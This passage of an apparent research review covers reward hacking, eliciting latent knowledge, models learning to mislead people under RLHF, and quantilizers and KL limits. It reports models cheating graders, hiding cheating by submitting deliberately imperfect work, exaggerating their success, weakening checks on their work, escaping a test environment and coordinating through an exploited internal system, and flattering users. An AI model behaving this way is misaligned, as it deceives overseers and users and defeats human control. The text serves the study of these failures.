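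Another participant in the discussion thought it more than 50% likely that character training would last. In character training, developers train a model to behave like a particular kind of person, such as an honest and careful scientist, and they could repeat this while the model learns. Byrnes doubts that it would keep working. The statement "I will be honest" produces honesty in a model because honest behaviour usually follows such statements in human text. The further the model moves from that text, the less reason there is to expect this connection to hold. A separate AI judge that never changed would avoid this problem, but strong optimisation would find the judge's errors, as it finds a reward model's.

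This objection is convincing for a system that learns alone for centuries, but weaker for one that people check and retrain every few months, since they can also update the judge. On Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, retraining the reward model on fresh ratings in k equal stages raises the final true reward by β·d·ln k, if α and β stay constant. The objection is therefore a far better reason to worry about learning without human oversight than to believe that every superintelligence will be ruthless.

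The fourth step also leaves out inner alignment. A system trained on a reward does not necessarily have that reward as its goal, or even represent it. Whether training on results gives a model that goal is an empirical question.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work. As long as it rewards the right thing, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then compared how the two copies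 behaved.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to snapshots from a training run of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, before it had any safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training and 16 points early on.

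Reinforcement learning seems to have taught this model to respond to its grader's preferences in particular, at least on the coding tasks tested, rather than only making the late snapshot better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this with trivial preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

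That somewhat supports Byrnes's fourth step, since the model began as an imitator of human text. But breaking a promise to finish a coding task is very different from being indifferent to whether people live or die, and the snapshots predate the training stage meant to prevent such behaviour.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Frontier models of 2025 and 2026 have hacked their rewards often enough to interfere with measuring their abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested o3 before its release and reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one research task, it did so in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have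 been harder.

A year later, the problem made one of METR's main measurements nearly meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because OpenAI could evidently catch it, but said that a sudden drop in later models might mean they had learned to hide it.

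Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects other cases from 2026:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one set of tasks.
- The software company Cursor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.
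- Transluce, a research group, studied coding sessions with real users. It found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of sessions severe.

The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. For more than two months beforehand, models in training had been exploiting an internal OpenAI system to exchange messages and coordinate. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July, removed the models' access and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to use the system. Training would have reinforced the earlier exploits if they had raised the models' scores.

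Models sometimes conceal what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a system card (a developer's report on a new model) in which Anthropic describes a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may become untrustworthy elsewhere too. According to Rogero's account of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, models that learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. This is worrying because casual conversations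 are the easiest place to look for the bad behaviour.

### What reduced the problem

The largest measured improvement came from making cheating harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long office-style tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in which they could either do the work or take a shortcut. When Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and limited what the models could read, the rate of hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits.

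Asking models not to cheat is easier but unreliable. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible tasks. A model can pass these only by cheating, so the rates are much higher than on ordinary work. The table compares them with Thaman's result and with a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces.

| Change | Test | Hacking before | Hacking after |
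|---|---|---|---|
| More secure environment | Thaman's tasks, 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Instruction not to hack | Impossible coding, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Instruction not to hack | Impossible coding, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Instruction not to hack | Impossible computer use, Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Instruction not to hack | Impossible computer use, Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
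| "Please do not cheat" | METR's 2025 test | 80% | 80% |

Instructions work better when they name the exact exploit or offer an honest alternative. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), models had to complete a list of tasks, one of which had no description. When the researchers told them to skip any task they couldn't do, no model fabricated more than 7% of its answers. Forbidding specific exploits also made every model cheat less, except one that rarely cheated anyway, but developers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of.

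In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable. The model may still hack, but doing so no longer defies its instructions, so training doesn't reward disobedience. The main aim is to keep reward hacking from leading to deception and sabotage. Rogero writes that the method was more successful in Anthropic's experiments than training on human feedback, but that the reason it works is poorly understood.

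Anthropic's alignment blog reports that developers may find it hard to pick an effective prompt for this method in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can hide the broader misbehaviour, which then returns in particular contexts. The email assistant, for example, might behave well in every test conversation but still deceive people when a message resembles one of its training tasks.

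### Outcome training or greater capability

Models trained more heavily on results are usually also more capable, and a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. The best attempts to separate the effect of the training from the effect of capability compare models trained from the same starting point.

Two of Thaman's 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same design and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, although they completed similar shares of the tasks, 78% and 81%. Greater ability can hardly explain a gap that large. But part of the gap may come from R1-Zero's lack of training on good answers rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

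Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings that ranged from programming to customer service. The rate of hacking rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%, and rose most in programming, which featured heavily in the training. The 32% increase came from the pair in which both models had already learned to imitate written reasoning, so it may be the fairest estimate of what the later training added. However, that training was not purely reinforcement learning. Differences in ability also confound the comparison, because some of the earlier models got stuck before they could cheat.

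Greater ability does not make hacking inevitable. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of Thaman's standard tasks and never hacked, while o3 completed 87.9% and hacked in 11.8% of cases. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning too, so the rest of a model's training evidently matters. On harder versions of the tasks, however, Opus 4.5 hacked 1.2% of the time, and all 13 models hacked more often. The surveys in Rogero's report disagree about how capability relates to hacking. Two found that more capable models generally hack more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third found that they hack less.

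A proxy can also fail without reinforcement learning. Rogero gives the example of a system trained to diagnose pneumonia from labelled X-rays. It partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on images from other hospitals.

Together, these comparisons make it likely that training on results increases reward hacking beyond what greater ability would explain, but they don't reliably show by how much. They also don't show whether models learn to cheat because cheating earned rewards in training, or because long reasoning about how to succeed leads to it anyway. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell, since only the developers can see what behaviour the training rewarded. More secure training environments should prevent much of the problem if rewarded cheating is the main cause, but will help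 less if the reasoning itself is.

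## When the teacher cannot judge the answer

People can often check work they could never have done. Nobody could write a formal proof millions of lines long by hand, but a proof checker can confirm every step, so a mathematician only has to read the statement of the theorem. A beginner who loses to a chess program can still see that her king is in checkmate.

On tasks like these, the reward stays accurate as the learner gets better. A learner can search through a million candidate proofs, and any that pass the checker are still proofs. So it is safe in one respect for the learner to surpass its teacher, because an accepted answer is correct however the learner found it. But the check doesn't cover anything else the learner does, and many checks, such as test suites, are weaker than a proof checker.

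With other tasks, the teacher can neither do the work nor check it. A government that reforms its pension system won't know for decades how well the reform worked, and it will never see what the alternatives would have done. An engineer might ask one AI system whether another will behave well once it runs a power grid, but she can only test the second system before it has that power. Training still needs a reward, so developers may have to reward whichever answer she finds most convincing. A more capable learner can raise that reward either by being right more often or by being more persuasive.

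### Inaccessible information

Christiano calls information accessible if people can get it from a model, either because they can check the answer themselves or because a model they trained on checkable questions also happens to get this answer right. He calls the rest inaccessible.

Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next, because they can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict her well, the model may learn to represent her thoughts in detail. But its training doesn't reward it for describing those thoughts, and it would need additional mechanisms to do so. Similarly, it is easier to train a model to predict what a bank statement will show than to report how much money the customer really has. It is also easier to train a model to predict whether an argument will convince people than to judge whether the argument is correct.

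Developers could reward the model for plausible and consistent answers to inaccessible questions. Christiano objects that honest reporting is only one way to earn this reward. The model could also replace each question with the question of which answer will most please its trainer. This second question is accessible, so a model that understands people can answer it well. If the email teacher asks her assistant whether a client has lost patience with her, it can give its best estimate or the answer she will rate most highly. The second policy may also be simpler, since it doesn't require a way to put the model's picture of the client into words.

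People could try to manage without inaccessible information. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured numbers. The company would let its software decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither would show up in the tests. A rival AI system with a measurable long-term goal, such as total profit over 50 years, could use all the information it had, while people who wanted a good future could use only what their own systems reported. Christiano considered the argument informal enough that one of its gaps might allow a solution.

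### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

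Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still in place. Both predicted videos show a diamond, so both get a good rating. But the predictor could only predict the second video by modeling what the thief would do to the camera. In that sense, it has the information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system like this to report such information.

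The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer the hard ones honestly. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words.
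- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label a person gives | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | A crooked photograph of the diamond | No | No | No |
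| The thief fakes the picture perfectly and takes it | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, which is the case that matters. Developers leave such cases out of the training data because they can't label them reliably. On the remaining cases, both reporters have the same loss, however many examples the developers collect.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a trick fools people into mislabelling 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 99% of the labels and a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator.

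The simulator may also be simpler than the translator. It needs a model of how a person draws conclusions from a video, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator must connect human concepts to the predictor's concepts, which could be very different. If the predictor represents the room as a vast number of atoms, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in the room. Suppose the simulator always takes 10 million parameters, while the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one. A preference for simple reporters would then select the translator at first and the simulator later, as the predictor improved.

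### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal in a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method, even though it might still work on the systems people build. They chose this strict standard because a method that works only for weaker systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

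One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits one. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong. She knows what she did and labels the case "no", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches all her labels, but it still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

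The builder can then give the operator AI assistants that help her understand more, so that she can label a wider range of cases. But training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take much more computation than training the predictor did, and developers who used that extra computation might lose to rivals who didn't.

Another proposal is to reward the reporter for answering early. The predictor usually has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show, so a direct translator could answer before a human simulator, which needs the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if the tampering can't be noticed. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering will succeed, it has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but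 not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter could therefore answer earlier than the direct translator by saying "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. That answer is wrong if the thief then takes the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later invited outsiders to suggest methods. It said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it had found a counterexample to every method it had thought of. One idea from the contest, described in *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers in ways unrelated to the diamond.

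In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The problem was still open in mid-2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave it a precise mathematical form. They proved two results about learners that are as good as possible at earning the evaluator's approval:

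- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the learner can learn their pattern, every such learner simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the method has no preference among equally capable learners.

One example is a system that learns to find bugs from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. The system could learn to say whether the code works, or to say what the engineer would conclude. Both fit the verdicts equally well, and they give different answers only when a flaw is too subtle for the engineer to see.

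The proofs assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty can arise even without the alien concepts that Christiano and colleagues focused on. But the paper's theorems are weaker than its title suggests. The second result shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely one is. Real training tends to produce some equally accurate networks rather than others, and nobody has shown whether this tendency favours honesty. Friedl and colleagues propose no solution, but suggest that developers might get around the theorem by using feedback on what happens inside a network.

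### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a language model an incentive similar to the reporter's, because people reward the answers that look right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

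After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, but the models were hardly ever right more often than before.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
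| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Suppose half of all programs are correct and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones. The last row would then mean that 75% of approved programs were correct before training and only 65% afterwards. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Those programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers.

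Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered, and the reward model didn't see the stories. About a third of the programming problems had also lost some of their text. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two versions.

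*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They argue that many companies have to cut long texts, and that a reward model without the story stands in for people who have no time to read it. The second argument is reasonable, since a judge that can't see the evidence is much like a teacher who can't check the answer. But the model in training couldn't see most of the evidence either, so the reading experiment didn't test the dangerous case, in which the learner knows the answer and the teacher doesn't. Together, the reading experiment and the rerun suggest that models learn to be right when the reward can track the truth, and may learn to be persuasive when it can't.

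*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the dangerous case. In its simulated shop, an assistant could see each product's details, but the customer could see only the price. Before training on customers' satisfaction, the assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 11.8% of cases where it could see that the product lacked it. After training, it did so in 67.9%. When its information didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model had only 8 billion parameters and was trained to maximize immediate satisfaction, so these rates can't be used to estimate those of a current commercial assistant.

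Evidence from larger models is mostly about flattery. According to research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), human raters tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in the raters' choices carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

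The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes two recent studies. In one, researchers trained five models to sound warmer, which raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on important tasks and made them more likely to affirm false beliefs. In the other, models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Users preferred this, even though it made them less willing to repair their conflicts with others. Training a system on users' approval would therefore reinforce such endorsements.

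People may not learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them unless they find out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants gave their own answers, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and on one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without this feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, a difference that was not significant. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

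The assistants in this experiment were following instructions to argue for one side, so the experiment doesn't show what training on approval does. But it suggests that a teacher who never finds out which of a system's answers were right can't rely on a general sense of whether the system is trustworthy.

### Looking for the truth inside the model

If a model that gives false answers still represents the truth internally, developers might be able to extract the truth from those internal representations. Models trained on vast amounts of text plausibly do represent it. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large models trained on faulty labels were often more accurate than the labels, apparently because they could already represent the task well.

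Liang and colleagues also found that training changed their assistant's claims much more than its apparent beliefs. They estimated its beliefs from the probability it gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. This is encouraging, but multiple-choice answers are still model outputs. If a model had learned to mislead people in that format too, its beliefs would appear to have changed even if they had not.

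A probe avoids this problem. It is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a program the model wrote is flawed. Earlier researchers tested one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than chance.

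They concluded that success on deliberately deceptive models may not carry over to models that mislead people by accident. The warning is fair, but the probe may have had nothing to find in the accidental cases. A sleeper agent's behaviour depends on whether the trigger has appeared in its input, so its internal activity has to reflect that. When a small model writes a wrong program, its internal activity may contain no sign of the error, especially if it was never given the whole problem.

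Even a successful probe could be a human simulator. Developers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. If the labels are all correct, an internal signal for "this is true" and one for "people believe this" fit them equally well. Researchers could tell the two apart by hiding evidence from the people who supply the labels, then checking whether the probe's output matches the labels or the facts. But a probe that passed might only be tracking what a better-informed person would believe, and would then fail on anything no person understands.

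## Limiting how far the learner departs from the teacher

When a teacher can't judge the learner's answers, she can at least limit how far its behaviour strays from her own. A perfect copy would be as safe as she is but no more able, so a useful limit has to let the learner differ from her somewhat.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying a person and maximising a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market. A system that only maximised its winnings would not care whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer works like this:

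1. Start with the actions the teacher might take and the probability of each. A behavioural clone can supply these.
2. Rank the actions by score and keep the best ones, until their probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With q = 1, the quantilizer simply copies the teacher. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action she might ever take.

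Write D(a) for the teacher's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The actions that survive step 2 have a total probability of q, so step 3 divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

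The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the teacher's. The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the designers reward the wrong thing and don't know which actions are harmful.

If q is 0.01 and the teacher has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The same limit applies to good actions, so if the teacher would find a brilliant move once in a million attempts, the quantilizer will find it at most once in 10,000. Raising the limit on good actions also raises it on disastrous ones, so a quantilizer is most useful when the teacher already does the right thing fairly often.

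Best-of-n sampling has the same upper bound, with 1/n in place of q. A draft with probability p has at most an np chance of appearing among n drafts. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends approximating a quantilizer by sampling from a base model in roughly this way.

### Choosing q

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the score and a hidden part that the designers left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and costs the teacher k on average. Then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus k/q. With invented scores and k = 0.1, the guarantee looks like this:

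| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The designers see only the score, which improves every time they lower q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to turning a knob that seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

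If the hidden part can only be negative, no method offers a better guarantee than quantilization. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a learner makes any action far more likely than the teacher does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. A learner that maximises a weighted sum of score and resemblance to the teacher can have this problem too, because it tends to settle on a single action.

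The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be large in either direction. For example, some of the email teacher's dull, low-scoring messages may keep her clients loyal. A quantilizer could stop sending those messages while making her mistakes more often. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the realistic assumption for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions can have large and distant consequences. Quantilizers therefore suit limited tasks in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

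Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, approximating them by training clones on only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, but the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent exploited the score and did worse on the real aim than the quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these were approximations trained on a few hundred or a few thousand games.

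Departures from the teacher are harder to limit in long tasks. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes 20 separate decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it would be for the teacher. An assistant could leak a confidential file by putting one line of it in each of 20 emails, even if the teacher might innocently have sent any one of those lines. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for doing so in tasks with finitely many states.

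A quantilizer might also build or become something that isn't a quantilizer. MIRI answers that it will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if the teacher would rarely do so. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's answer works if the teacher's job is writing emails, but it's much weaker if the job is building optimisers.

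### KL penalties and the Rényi family

Developers of language models usually instead use the KL penalty from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the learner-first divergence. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy makes no reply more than exp(R/λ) times as likely as under the reference policy. This limit is very high when λ is small relative to R.

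KL divergence is also an average, so a policy with a modest divergence can still make one action far more likely. Suppose designers allow a divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 reaches that limit, since its divergence can be as high as ln 22,026, or about 10. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 2.2%, while other policies with the same divergence can raise it to 76%.

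Limiting total variation distance works less well than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. With a limit of 0.01, the learner could take such an action 1% of the time even if the teacher would never take it. A KL limit prevents this because the learner can't take any action that is impossible under the reference policy.

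Quantilizers and KL penalties both belong to a family based on Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders put more weight on outcomes that P makes much more likely than Q does, and at infinite order only the largest increase counts. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* considers a learner that maximises its score minus a multiple of its Rényi divergence from an imitation of the teacher:

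| Order α | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost always the highest-scoring action, with a tiny probability left for everything else the imitation might do |
| 1 | The imitation's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(score/λ) and rescaled |
| Infinity | A quantilizer, with q determined by the strength of the penalty |

At any order above zero, a stronger penalty moves the learner away from maximisation and towards imitation.

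The same post gives an example where this approach fails. A person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku, but the AI system can't do it the way the person does. When it imitates how the person fills in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer built on it with q = 0.01 will succeed at most 1% of the time. A lower order would let the learner succeed by making its own method far more likely, but then nothing ensures that it solves the puzzle in a humanlike way. As with the block-stacking robot, the person may have to adapt their method to one the machine can imitate.

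### Measuring distance from a copy

Limiting how far the learner departs from the teacher requires a reference policy to compare the learner with. The teacher's own probabilities for each action aren't available, so developers use a model trained to imitate people as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution makes the limit unreliable.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Suppose the email teacher never discloses a client's medical records, but her clone does so once in 1,000 opportunities. The teacher-first divergence, which cloning minimises, is only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. A learner that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite learner-first divergence from the teacher. If the learner is allowed to diverge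 from the clone by about 6.9 nats, it can disclose the records every time.

More data would make the clone less likely to disclose records in familiar situations, but not necessarily in new ones. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the teacher and gives each a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. For any program that predicts her well, there is a longer one that predicts the same things until some event E happens, then switches to maximising reward. If E has never happened, no data can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch a non-negligible probability, even if the teacher would never behave that way.

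Their Theorem 1 shows how cheaply a learner can exploit this. Let ξ be the imitator, U the learner's reward function, h the history so far, and v any level of expected reward below the best achievable. When an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies, in bits,

D(π‖ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the thing in brackets. The third term accounts for a number used in the search for a good policy, and d is a small constant. If the reward and the new event are simple to describe, the learner can get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the teacher is, how much data the imitator has seen or how long the task goes on afterwards.

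Suppose the whole description took 100 bits. The imitator by itself might switch with a probability of only 2^−100, too low for anyone ever to see it happen. A learner could switch deliberately, with a one-time addition of 100 bits, or about 69 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. Over a million tokens, that is less than 0.0001 nats per token, so developers who watch only the per-token average would notice almost nothing.

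Each event can be unprecedented only once, so more data leaves fewer simple unprecedented events. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows that a bad policy fits within the limit, but not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment with a language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate classifier gave the learner a reward from 0 to 1 according to how positive each student reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the learner could depart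 from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

This limit was stricter than the usual fixed penalty per token. Cohen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty either stopped restraining the learner once it discovered a rewarding strategy or was so high that the learner never improved.

With a limit of 20 nats, the learner, playing the teacher in a conversation, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the learner could collect many of these rewards. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

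The learner used most of its allowance on the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself was likely to produce more, so leaving further turns empty used little of the allowance. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. GPT-3.5 preferred Mixtral's own conversations to the 10-nat learner's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat learner's in 89%.

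A policy that always does something the reference policy does once in 22,026 times has a divergence of 10 nats from it. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the learner was further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. Their inference is reasonable, but they did not check it against the data. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies having short descriptions, but silence would be simple even if it weren't the best strategy.

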